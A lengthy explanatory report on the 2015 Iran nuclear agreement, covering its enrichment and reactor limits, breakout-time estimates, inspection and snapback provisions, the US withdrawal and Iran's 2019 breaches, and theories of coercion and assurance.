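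In March 2005 Iran offered to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under continuous inspection and expand later. The 2015 agreement let it run about 5,000. After ten years of sanctions, sabotage and threats, the permitted program was no smaller than the one Iran had first proposed, but Iran accepted a ten-year limit on centrifuges and a small, fixed stockpile of enriched uranium. The Europeans might have obtained similar limits in 2005, before Iran installed its first production cascade, if they had been willing to discuss enrichment.

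## What the 2015 agreement limited and how inspectors checked it

Under the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and much wider inspections, and the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. The agreement was a set of political promises, not a treaty. On 20 July 2015, six days after the talks ended, all fifteen members of the Security Council voted to endorse it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* contains the full agreement and adds rules, some of which bind every UN member.

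### Limits on enrichment

The main limits were on the number of centrifuges, the level of enrichment and the stock of enriched uranium. Most applied from 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had finished a first round of changes.

| What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Tests with uranium on only four advanced models, without keeping the product | 10 years |
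| Enrichment no higher than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| No enrichment and no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years |
| No new heavy-water reactors and no plants to extract plutonium | 15 years |
| IAEA surveillance of the main centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium from the ore plants | 25 years |
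| No work on designing a nuclear explosive | No end date |

The agreement let Iran keep 5,060 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges enriching at Natanz, and another 1,044 at Fordow that would not enrich uranium. The other 13,000 or so went into a hall at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. Iran did not have to destroy them, but it had to remove the pipes, valves and frequency inverters that served them, so restarting a cascade would mean rebuilding it. The 1,008 IR-2ms in storage were the most valuable because, at about 4 separative work units a year each, they could have done nearly as much enrichment as all 5,060 working IR-1s.

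Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a broken one, and only after inspectors had confirmed the breakage. If 10 per cent of the machines failed each year, Iran would need about 500 replacements a year, so the 12,000 spares would last more than two decades. The agreement allowed Iran to make new IR-1s only if the stock of spares fell to 500. Iran therefore had no legitimate reason to make IR-1 rotors during the ten years, and inspectors who found new rotors would know that something was wrong.

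At 0.9 SWU a year each, Iran's 5,060 IR-1s would produce about 1,450 kg of 3.67 per cent hexafluoride a year, enough to reach the 300 kg limit on its stock in 11 weeks. Iran had to sell any excess abroad in return for natural uranium, or dilute it. It also had to turn its remaining oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent into reactor fuel, export it or dilute it. The negotiators also settled the old dispute over fuel for the Tehran research reactor. If Iran could not buy the fuel commercially, the other parties would supply oxide enriched to just under 20 per cent in batches of about 5 kg, and would send each batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had used the previous one.

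Fordow became a physics and technology center. Two of its six remaining cascades were to make stable (non-radioactive) isotopes in partnership with Russia, and the other four would stand idle. Iran kept the mountain site, with centrifuges in it, but agreed not to use it for uranium for 15 years.

The limits on research were meant to delay the better centrifuges that would eventually replace the IR-1. Iran could test small numbers of IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges with uranium, but had to remix the enriched gas with the waste through welded pipes, so that the tests would produce data but no enriched uranium. It could design new models on computers, but needed approval from the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat, to build a prototype. These rules loosened before the ten years were up. From the end of the eighth year Iran could build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, at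 first without rotors, and after eight and a half years it could test up to 30 of each.

### The Arak reactor

Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. Iran had designed the unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak to run on natural uranium, which would have made it a good source of weapons plutonium. Under the agreement Iran had to remove the vessel that would have held the core, fill its openings with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a new design. The new reactor would have no more than 20 megawatts of thermal power and use fuel enriched to 3.67 per cent.

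The annex on the new design estimates that after about 250 days of running, the spent core would contain about 850 grams of plutonium-239, or about 78 per cent of its plutonium. Bomb designers prefer more than 90 per cent. Each core would hold about 1.1 kg of plutonium in total, so a significant quantity of 8 kg would take more than seven cores and about five years of continuous running. Iran also promised to ship the spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor operated and, for 15 years, to build no plant that could extract the plutonium. Iran probably found all this easier to accept than the limits on enrichment, because it had never run the reactor.

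### How the limits added up to a year

American officials said repeatedly that these limits would keep Iran's breakout time at 12 months, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* recounts. The official calculation drew on classified data, but the agreement's own numbers come close to the same result:

$$t = \frac{S_{\text{bomb}} - S_{\text{stock}}}{N \times s}$$

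Here $S_{\text{bomb}}$ is the work needed to make a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from natural uranium, about 5,360 SWU if the waste holds 0.3 per cent uranium-235. $S_{\text{stock}}$ is the work already done on the permitted stock, $N$ is the number of centrifuges and $s$ is the work each does in a year.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2015), an American think tank, quotes two physicists who describe low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work", and gives this as the reason to cap it. Uranium makes up about 68 per cent of the weight of hexafluoride, so 300 kg of hexafluoride contains 203 kg of uranium. Each kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent represents about 4.66 SWU, or about 940 SWU for the whole stock. That leaves about 4,420 SWU of work. At 0.9 SWU a year each, 5,060 centrifuges supply 4,554 SWU a year, so they would need 11.6 months to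 finish it.

The result depends on several assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| As above | 11.6 months |
| Each IR-1 supplies 0.7 SWU a year | 15.0 months |
| Each IR-1 supplies 1 SWU a year | 10.5 months |
| Waste holds 0.4 per cent uranium-235 | 10.4 months |
| Iran also uses the 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow | 9.6 months |
| Iran reinstalls 340 stored IR-1s a month | 8.9 months |
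| Iran has no enriched uranium | 14.1 months |
| Iran has all the 3.67 per cent uranium it needs | 3.8 months |

The size of the enriched uranium stock matters most. With more than about 1,240 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the same 5,060 centrifuges could produce material for a bomb in under four months. Before the agreement, Iran had several times that amount. A critical brief from the Belfer Center estimated that if Iran kept the roughly 100 kg it produced each month, its breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months. That is roughly right, which is why Iran had to sell or dilute the surplus continually.

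Analysts disagreed about how much enrichment an IR-1 centrifuge could do. The Washington Institute, an American research group, estimated 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* defends a figure of about 1, arguing that Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly and so had little reason to hide what its machines could do. Part of the disagreement may come from units. Analysts measure separative work in kilograms of either uranium or hexafluoride, and 1 SWU in hexafluoride is only 0.68 in uranium, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*.

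The agreement also required Iran to remove most of the research cascades at the Natanz pilot plant. The Washington Institute had calculated before the deal that these cascades could supply 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year, and that leaving them in place would cut breakout time to about eight months.

Iran would probably also have brought machines back from storage, since it would no longer have been respecting the agreement. *Coming Up Short*, from the blog Strategic Simplicity, assumes two more cascades a month and calculates a total of about nine months, which matches the table, but it ignores the time Iran would lose to rearranging pipes and to breakdowns. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* concludes that breakout under the limits would have taken more than a year, and the same group's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* warns that published estimates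 often describe the worst case. A range of nine to 15 months seems fair. Even nine months is three times the Washington Institute's estimate of three months for Iran before the limits.

If the Natural Resources Defense Council is right that an eighth of a significant quantity is enough for a bomb, Iran could have made that much from half the permitted stock in about two weeks. But to build the bomb, its engineers would have had to go far beyond the feasibility studies that the IAEA described in 2015.

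### Inspection from the mine to the centrifuge

A breakout at Natanz would have been easy to see. Inspectors could visit the site every day for 15 years, and instruments on the pipes continuously measured the enrichment level of the gas. Electronic seals reported their status to the inspectors remotely. Iran agreed to raise the number of approved inspectors to between 130 and 150 and to give them long-term visas. It would generally accept only nationals of countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans.

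Undeclared plants, as Natanz and Fordow once were, posed a harder problem. To detect them, the agreement relied on monitoring the things any such plant would need.

Under the agreement, the IAEA could monitor the production of two centrifuge parts for 20 years: rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders, and bellows, the flexible joints that link sections of tube in some models. Inspectors would count and number every existing tube and bellows. Iran also had to declare the special machines and molds that make these parts and let the agency monitor them continuously.

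The agreement also let inspectors track all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills produce from mined ore, for 25 years. They would check how much Iran made or imported and confirm that all of it reached the conversion plant at Isfahan.

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, for the first time since 2006, and to return to the early-notice rule for new plants, which it had stopped following in 2007. Iran's government would ask parliament to ratify the protocol after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

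Iran's foreign purchases of listed nuclear goods, and of listed dual-use goods (those with both nuclear and civilian uses), had to go through a procurement channel. The exporting country described the item, the buyer and the intended use, and a working group of the parties then had up to 30 working days to decide. A party that didn't respond counted as consenting, but a single objection could block the sale, because only a consensus of the Joint Commission could overrule it. Under procedures published by the UN Security Council (2016), the Council could reject the group's recommendation within five working days. Otherwise, the recommendation was treated as approved. The IAEA could check where Iran used the nuclear goods, and the exporting country could check the dual-use goods. The channel made any purchase outside it suspicious, whatever the buyer's explanation. It was due to close after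 ten years.

These measures reinforced one another. To turn natural uranium into one bomb's worth of material a year at a secret plant, Iran would have needed about 6,000 IR-1s, or some 1,300 IR-2ms, with rotors from a workshop the inspectors did not know about. It would also have needed about six tonnes of uranium that had never passed through a monitored mill, and a second conversion plant to turn it into gas, because inspectors were watching the one at Isfahan. It would have had to import some of the materials. Starting with low-enriched uranium from Natanz would have reduced the work to about 1,460 SWU, which 1,600 IR-1s could do in a year. But Iran would have needed 838 kg of it and could keep only 203 kg, so the cap on the stock also made a secret plant harder to supply.

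A missing rotor or a shortfall of ore would have given inspectors grounds to investigate, even if they had not found the plant itself. With invented numbers, if Iran had to hide four activities and inspectors had a 40 per cent chance of noticing each, all four would go unnoticed about 13 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). That figure assumes the chances are independent, but a state that can hide a rotor workshop is probably also good at hiding the rest.

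Inspectors started from Iran's own list of its rotor tubes and bellows, and had no sure way to learn whether it had hidden some before making the list. A small hidden store would have mattered less the longer monitoring continued, as machines aged and broke. The agreement also banned computer models of nuclear explosions, certain detonation systems and other weapons-related research, but inspectors would still have depended on intelligence tips to discover a breach, as they had with the Amad Plan.

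### Disputed sites and the 24-day limit

If the IAEA suspected secret work at a site Iran had not declared, it had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing. Iran could offer another way to settle the matter, and the two sides had 14 days from the request to agree. If they did not, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it, for a total of up to 24 days.

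The commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It could decide by consensus or by five votes. The five Western members could therefore order access even if Iran, Russia and China all objected, but only if all five agreed.

Many critics thought 24 days was long enough for Iran to hide the evidence. The Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group, opposed the agreement. Its 2025 paper *Avoiding the Seven Deadly Sins of a Bad Iran Nuclear Deal* complains that inspectors had to petition Iran and then wait "over two weeks", and that military sites went unmonitored. The wait could exceed 24 days, because the count began only after Iran had given its explanation.

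Whether the delay matters depends on what Iran is hiding. Enriched uranium is very hard to clean up. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at its centrifuge workshop in Tehran for months and refurbished the building, but their swabs still found enriched uranium. Iran would also have difficulty moving thousands of centrifuges out of a hidden hall in three weeks without satellites detecting it. But it could remove a small laboratory that tests explosives without nuclear material in that time, and Parchin shows how much evidence demolition can destroy.

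Parchin is also the best argument for the rule, because the IAEA waited more than three and a half years to get in. The Additional Protocol alone sets no firm deadline for ending a dispute over access. The agreement added one and kept all of the agency's other rights.

Inspectors could request access to military sites, but the requests could not aim to interfere with military activities, and the agency had to give its reasons. Critics wanted access anywhere on demand, which a state was unlikely to accept unless it had lost a war. Still, the agency needed information before it could make a request, and for military sites most of that information would have come from the governments Iran trusted least.

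### Sanctions relief and snapback

Before it received sanctions relief, Iran had to store its excess centrifuges, reduce its stock of enriched uranium and disable the old core of the Arak reactor. On the day the IAEA confirmed these steps, the UN ended its earlier sanctions, the European Union dropped its oil embargo and most of its banking restrictions, and the United States stopped applying its secondary sanctions.

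American sanctions relief had a weaker legal basis than European relief. The president waived sanctions that Congress had written, and the administration would ask Congress to repeal them only after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Most of the ban on Americans trading with Iran stayed in force, with exceptions for passenger aircraft, carpets and food. The United States promised only its "best efforts in good faith" to keep the agreement going. Both sides could reverse their concessions, but Iran would need months to reinstall its centrifuges, while an American president could end the waivers with a signature.

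The UN sanctions posed a different difficulty, because Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore them if Iran cheated. The solution was snapback, which *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a reference work on the Council's practice, calls "novel". The Council normally has to adopt a resolution to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can veto it. Under snapback, the sanctions came back unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted.

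A government that believed Iran was in serious breach would first take the matter to the Joint Commission. This stage could last up to 35 days, including any review by foreign ministers or an advisory board, unless the parties agreed to extend it. The government could then notify the Council, which had 30 days to vote on continuing sanctions relief. If no member proposed a resolution to continue it within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, and the six earlier resolutions would apply again after the thirtieth day. Russia and China could not prevent this. If the dispute began with a refused inspection, about three months could pass between the IAEA's request and the return of sanctions.

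Snapback made the threat of UN sanctions credible because no one had to persuade Russia or China to support them during a crisis. Its main drawback was that it restored all the sanctions at once, and Iran had announced that it would then stop keeping its own commitments. Snapback therefore suited major violations better than small ones, for which a party could instead suspend some of its own commitments. To limit the effect on business, the Security Council exempted contracts that companies had already signed, if the work was consistent with both the agreement and the old sanctions.

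Iran had nothing comparable. If the United States restored its sanctions, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission and then reduce its own compliance, but it could not penalize the United States. In Pauly's terms, the negotiators had made the threat of punishment credible but had done much less to assure Iran that it would not be punished if it complied.

The snapback procedure, which let UN sanctions return without the risk of a veto, would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement formally took effect. The limits on Iran's uranium stock and enrichment level would last until January 2031. For more than five years, the parties would have had limits to enforce and no protection against a veto. Snapback brought back the old UN sanctions in September 2025, shortly before it expired, as JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation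 treaty* (2025) reported.

### Criticisms of the agreement

Opponents objected most to the expiry dates. Iran had given the IAEA an unpublished plan for its enrichment program in later years. After the Associated Press obtained it, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that Iran's breakout time would fall to four months by the thirteenth year. By the calculation above, that implies a capacity of about 13,000 SWU a year, nearly three times the starting level. Two years later the cap on the stock of low-enriched uranium would end, and with plenty of that uranium, a plant of that size would have a breakout time of about six weeks.

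The agreement stated openly that Iran's program would evolve gradually to a commercial scale and that Iran would eventually be treated like any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its defenders answered that even a breakout time of four months was longer than Iran's had been before the limits, and that the Additional Protocol and the ban on weapons research were supposed to continue. They could also argue that Iran had refused permanent limits, so the alternative was a shorter agreement or none. The critics were right that the agreement postponed the problem of a large Iranian program. Whether a delay of 10 to 15 years was worthwhile depends on what would have happened without the agreement and whether the parties would have used the time to negotiate a successor.

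Some opponents rejected any enrichment in Iran. The Vandenberg paper says that uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent is already two-thirds of the way to weapons grade, and the share of the enrichment work is in fact slightly higher, at about 73 per cent. But that holds only for a state with enough of the material for a bomb. The 300 kg that Iran could keep represented about 18 per cent of the work needed for one.

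The agreement also left out Iran's missiles. Resolution 2231 "called upon" Iran not to work for eight years on ballistic missiles "designed to be capable" of carrying nuclear weapons. The resolution it replaced had used binding language and covered any missile capable of carrying them, whatever its designers intended. Iran could therefore test missiles and say it had designed them for ordinary warheads. The Council kept binding controls on sales of missile technology to Iran for eight years and on sales of major conventional arms for five. The Vandenberg paper criticizes these time limits because both controls had previously been open-ended.

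Obama's officials doubted that Iran would accept a wider deal, and they also argued that quarrels over missiles and armed groups would be more dangerous if Iran had a bomb. That is a reasonable defense of putting the nuclear program first, but leaving missiles out of the deal left the United States with grounds for further sanctions and Iran with a reason to doubt that settling the nuclear question would end the pressure.

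The treatment of Iran's past weapons work is harder to defend. The agreement required Iran to answer the IAEA's questions by 15 October 2015 and the agency to report by 15 December. Before anyone had seen the report, the six powers committed to follow it by proposing a resolution to the IAEA's board "with a view to closing the issue". Iran had to complete the agreed steps, but sanctions relief did not depend on whether its answers were true. The agency's findings contradicted Iran's denials, but the board closed the inquiry that December.

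Supporters of this arrangement thought controlling the uranium was more useful than getting a confession. They also had a practical reason not to demand one, since doing so could have ended the talks if Pauly is right about what governments fear from admitting past misconduct. The text still allowed the board to return to the subject if new evidence appeared.

The parties closed the file on Iran's past weapons work without a full account of it, which left a gap in what inspectors knew. How quickly Iran could turn enriched uranium into a weapon depended on what its engineers had learned before 2004 and what they had kept. A full account would have given inspectors names, workshops and equipment to check. The archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 showed that Iran had preserved many records of the weapons work, and it gave opponents of the agreement new evidence that the parties had closed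 the file too early.

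## The agreement in force and the US withdrawal, 2016 to 2019

By 16 January 2016, Iran had earned sanctions relief by shipping out about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium and taking two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017). Iran then kept to the main limits for almost three and a half years, although the United States left the agreement after a little over two.

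### What the inspectors found

The IAEA reported to its board every quarter on each of the agreement's limits. In the first report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2016), inspectors found Iran within its limits on centrifuges, enrichment level and enriched uranium stockpile, with no nuclear material at Fordow. A year after the agreement took effect, the IAEA (2017) confirmed that Iran had moved the surplus centrifuges from Fordow into monitored storage on time. The extra monitoring cost about €9.2 million a year, which member states paid through voluntary contributions.

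Iran twice exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which the old design of the Arak reactor would have needed. Inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes on 17 February 2016, and a week later Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad. In November the stock reached 130.1 tonnes, six days after the IAEA's Yukiya Amano had raised the matter with Salehi. Iran's plant could make 16 tonnes a year, so the first excess was about three weeks of production and the second about two days. Neither brought Iran closer to a bomb, since it had no working reactor to put the water in. Amano still told his board that Iran should avoid such situations to maintain international confidence.

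The Institute for Science and International Security noted in its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* that the IAEA never called Iran fully compliant, and it suspected the agency of leaving out disputes on purpose. The agency's reports did omit figures that earlier ones had given, such as the exact size of the uranium stock, which made outside checking harder. But the agency's job was to verify facts, and the Joint Commission was supposed to decide whether they amounted to a breach. The agency also could not yet rule out undeclared nuclear material in Iran. It said it was still evaluating the question, and inspectors had only just regained the wider access needed to answer it.

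U.S. intelligence agencies took a similar view of the main limits. In their annual threat assessment of February 2018, they judged that the agreement had lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a weapon from a few months to about a year, provided Iran kept to the major provisions. They also said it had improved inspectors' access, as The Washington Times (2018) reported in an article contrasting their findings with Donald Trump's criticism. They had given the same one-year estimate in 2016.

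Opponents of the agreement drew some of their evidence from the same assessments. According to Long War Journal's *Parsing the Iran portions of the 2018 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2018), the agencies had warned about Iran's missiles and its support for terrorism in much the same terms every year since 2015. The agreement had therefore done roughly what its text promised on uranium, but had no visible effect on missiles or support for terrorism, which it did not cover.

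### Why Iran gained less than it hoped

Iran's economy grew by 13.4 per cent in 2016, mostly because it could sell its oil again. But Iran had also expected foreign banks and investors to return, and few large ones did. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei complained that Iran still had trouble with banking and with bringing its money home, and accused Washington of frightening companies away.

The remaining sanctions were part of the trouble. Most Americans still could not trade with Iran, so American banks could not handle its dollar payments. The Revolutionary Guards stayed on the US sanctions list for reasons unrelated to the nuclear program, and a European company could not easily tell whether an Iranian partner secretly belonged to them. Pauly cites Richard Nephew, who had helped run the sanctions at the State Department, to explain why companies feared this so much. American officials had deliberately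 encouraged the belief that the Guards were everywhere in Iran's economy, to scare companies away even from legal business. The belief outlasted the sanctions it was meant to reinforce, and Nephew later doubted that the tactic had been worth it.

Banks also remembered that the French bank BNP Paribas had paid the United States almost $9 billion in 2014 for handling payments for Iran, Sudan and Cuba. The profit on Iranian business was small compared with a penalty of that size. Obama's officials went to companies to explain what was now legal, but banks' lawyers also had to consider the next administration, because a ten-year loan would outlast at least one American president. In November 2016, a week after Trump's election, the House of Representatives voted to extend existing sanctions legislation, as JURIST (2016) reported.

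Iran's weak and opaque banks would have deterred some investors in any case. Still, the American experience suggests that sanctions are easier to impose than to lift, because a government can order banks to stop dealing with a country but can't order them to start again.

### The Tehran archive and the case for leaving

Trump had promised during his campaign to renegotiate or abandon what he called the worst deal ever. A 2015 law required the president to certify several things every 90 days, including that Iran was complying. Trump did so reluctantly in April and July 2017, on his advisers' recommendation. In October he declined, saying the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. He continued to sign the waivers that kept the sanctions suspended, but in January 2018 he said he would not sign them again unless European governments agreed to fix the agreement's flaws.

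Like earlier critics, the Trump administration objected to the deal's expiry dates and its omission of missiles. It also argued that sanctions relief gave money to a government that armed Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Houthis in Yemen and Bashar al-Assad's side in the Syrian war. John Bolton, who became national security adviser in April 2018, complained that the deal had not ended Iran's nuclear ambitions, missile tests, support for terrorism or regional expansion. On this view, the United States should use its financial power while Iran's program was still small, because waiting would let Iran grow richer and harder to pressure.

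Israel then produced new evidence about Iran's past nuclear work. On the night of 31 January 2018, Mossad agents broke into a warehouse on the outskirts of Tehran, cut open safes with torches and took some 55,000 pages and 163 discs, which they estimated to be about a fifth of the files there. Benjamin Netanyahu presented the material on television on 30 April and argued that Iran had lied about its weapons work.

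The documents indicated that senior Iranian leaders had approved the plan for five warheads around 1999, with a budget of $100 million, and planned to test a device by 2003. They described tunnels under the Parchin military complex for shaping uranium metal into bomb cores. The tunnels were nearly finished when the halt order came in 2003, but Iran had not installed the equipment. According to the files, the planners intended the plant at Fordow to make weapons-grade uranium, which makes Iran's later claim that the plant was a backup for Natanz hard to accept.

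Pauly compared the published files with what the IAEA had reported before 2015. The agency already knew about most of the work, including the preparations for a test. The files newly revealed the tunnels, and showed that Iran had received more foreign help and more foreign bomb designs than the agency had described. Israel chose which documents to release and had strong reason to publish the most alarming first, so the overlap is good evidence that the files added detail more than they changed the overall picture.

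Supporters of withdrawal treated the files as proof that Iran had given the IAEA false answers in 2015, but the six powers had not made sanctions relief depend on those answers. Nobody has shown that the files recorded weapons work under way in 2018. They showed that Iran had kept its weapons designs, which made the limits on uranium more important, because Iran would still need enriched uranium to build a weapon from them.

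A harder objection came from the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli research institute, which argued that inspectors had no way to follow the experts who would do the weapons work, and that American intelligence had often missed such work in other countries. Leaving the agreement did not make weapons work easier to detect, and it put at risk the monitoring that was effective.

Supporters of staying in the agreement made a mostly practical case. The cap on enriched uranium ran until 2031, so the United States had more than a decade to seek a longer agreement. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that leaving could lead to war. Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in Obama's White House, said Trump was mistaken if he thought he could restore international sanctions and force Iran into a better deal. Samore was right that Trump would not get a better deal,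 but he underestimated what American sanctions could do without international support.

### Withdrawal and maximum pressure

On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement and would restore all the sanctions it had suspended. He had not taken any complaint through the Joint Commission, and the other parties said that Iran was keeping to the limits. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most of the Security Council said it had given up that right by leaving.

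Two weeks after the withdrawal, Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, listed twelve demands on Iran. Three were nuclear: a full account of past weapons work, a permanent end to enrichment, and access for inspectors anywhere in the country. One concerned missiles and another the release of foreign prisoners. The other seven required Iran to stop supporting armed groups across the region, pull its forces out of Syria and end its threats against its neighbors. In return, Pompeo offered to lift sanctions and restore diplomatic relations. The administration called the policy maximum pressure.

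The sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November 2018. Other governments opposed them, but foreign companies again risked losing access to the American market if they bought Iranian oil. Washington gave eight of Iran's customers temporary exemptions, but in May 2019 it refused to renew any. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to under 500,000 by 2020, less than half the level they had fallen to under the earlier sanctions. The rial lost most of its value.

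This surprised the people who had designed the agreement. Obama's and Iran's negotiators had both expected the other parties to make a unilateral American exit ineffective, according to Colin Kahl, then an adviser to Vice President Joe Biden. They had assumed that the United States would be isolated. Having watched European governments join the earlier sanctions, they concluded that pressure on Iran required those governments' consent. But pressure on companies with business in America depended mainly on the US Treasury.

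### Europe's payment channel

European governments tried to give Iran some of the benefits that Washington had withdrawn. In May 2018 the European Commission moved to revive a 1996 law that forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. The law had little effect. A company could avoid breaking it by saying it was leaving Iran for commercial reasons. The French oil company Total, which had a large gas project there, left within months.

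In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company in Paris called INSTEX, meant to let firms trade with Iran without banks having to move money into or out of the country. If a German firm sold €1 million of medicine to Iran and an Italian firm bought €1 million of Iranian pistachios, the Italian firm would pay the German one through INSTEX. A partner company in Tehran would arrange for the Iranian buyer of the medicine to pay the pistachio grower.

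The scheme works only if trade in the two directions roughly balances. Europe had bought mainly oil from Iran, and INSTEX did not handle oil because its founders feared American penalties. It handled only food and medicine, which American sanctions already exempted in principle. It completed its first transaction in March 2020, did very little afterward, and was closed by its owners in 2023. The channel could keep payments out of the American banking system but could not protect the companies making them from American penalties, and the companies that mattered to Iran had more to lose in the United States than they could earn in Iran.

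### Iran waits, then breaks the limits

For a year after the American withdrawal, Iran kept to the limits. In January 2019 American intelligence agencies reported that it was still implementing the agreement and working with the other parties to salvage some economic benefit, according to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace. Iran may have hoped that Europe would provide that benefit, or that American voters would replace Trump in 2020. It also had reason not to give Europe grounds to join the American pressure.

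That calculation changed in the spring of 2019, when the United States ended the oil exemptions and threatened sanctions on anyone who helped Iran export surplus enriched uranium or store its heavy water abroad. Iran had relied on such exports to stay below the agreed caps, so American policy now penalized one way of complying, though Iran could still have diluted its uranium or made less. On 8 May, exactly a year after Trump's announcement, Hassan Rouhani declared that Iran would stop observing the caps on enriched uranium and heavy water and would take a further step every 60 days unless the other parties restored its oil and banking business.

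| Date in 2019 | What Iran did | Limit it broke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Let its stock of enriched uranium pass the cap | 300 kg of hexafluoride |
| 8 July | Enriched uranium to about 4.5 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| September | Began enriching with advanced centrifuges and keeping the product | Tests only, with no product kept |
| November | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | No enrichment there for 15 years |
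| 17 November | Held 131.5 tonnes of heavy water | 130 tonnes |

The heavy-water figure comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Iran breaches another nuclear deal cap*. Inspectors could measure each breach because Iran left the monitoring in place. By early November, Iran held about 372 kg of enriched uranium, against a cap of 203 kg, counted as uranium metal. Under the previous section's assumptions, and treating the whole stockpile as 3.67 per cent enriched, this shortened Iran's breakout time from 11.6 months to about nine and a half. Rouhani's government said it would reverse every step if sanctions relief returned. The early breaches look like an attempt to gain bargaining leverage at low risk. Iran argued that the agreement itself entitled it to reduce its commitments once the United States had reimposed sanctions.

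Iran also applied pressure outside the nuclear field. The United States blamed it for attacks on tankers near the Persian Gulf in the summer of 2019 and for a September strike on a major Saudi oil plant. Iran denied responsibility. Washington had hoped that sanctions would bring Iran back to negotiate a broader agreement, but Khamenei ruled out talks with the United States. By the end of the year there was no new agreement, and Iran was no longer keeping to the limits in the old one.

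### The assurance dilemma

A steep fall in oil exports had also preceded Iran's concessions in 2013. Pauly treats the contrast as a natural experiment, because similar economic losses led to a bargain the first time and to defiance the second. He attributes the difference to assurance. In 2013 Iran had some reason to think that concessions would end the sanctions, but by 2019 it had seen the United States reimpose them while inspectors were still confirming its compliance.

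A simple inequality shows how this works. Suppose that punishment costs a government $c$ and that giving way costs it $v$. It expects punishment with probability $p$ if it refuses and with probability $q$ if it gives way. It will comply if

$$(p - q)\,c > v$$

A threat raises $p$, and an assurance lowers $q$. With $c = 100$, $v = 40$, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, the value of $c(p - q)$ is 60, which exceeds $v$, so the government gives way. If the punishment is already under way, $p = 1$. If the government also thinks the punishment will probably continue whatever it does, so that $q = 0.7$, then $c(p - q)$ falls to 30 and the government refuses. The coercer could still win compliance by raising $c$ above about 133, which fits Pauly's point that a target facing severe harm may gamble on a doubtful promise. But whatever makes the threat stronger may also raise $q$.

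Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), trace that difficulty to power itself. A strong state can punish easily, so its threats are believable. Its power also makes it easy to demand more after the target has given way, so its promises are less believable. More power can therefore help or hurt a coercer, depending on which effect is larger. They argue that a strong state can make its promises more believable by building a reputation for leaving alone those who comply. Such a reputation lowers $q$ without lowering $p$.

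They tested this in March 2018, two months before the American withdrawal, with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. Versions of the story differed in which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and in whether China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam over other islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its assurances less believable. When it had kept its earlier deal, they found its assurances more believable. They were more willing to accept China's demand when both the threat and the assurance were credible.

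The experiment isolates the mechanism better than historical cases can, but its respondents were ordinary citizens imagining a crisis with nothing to lose. Cebul and colleagues argue that leaders, who are more used to thinking ahead, should respond in the same direction, and they found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Even so, the study can't show how large the effect is for a government like Iran's, which weighs a foreign promise against its own survival.

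Pauly's historical cases provide some of what the survey lacks. In recordings, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", so he had little reason to cooperate. Libya's Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003 after Britain and the United States worked hard to assure him that he would not be attacked next. In 2011 their air forces helped to overthrow him. Iran agreed to the JCPOA four years later, so a coercing state with a damaged reputation can still make a deal.

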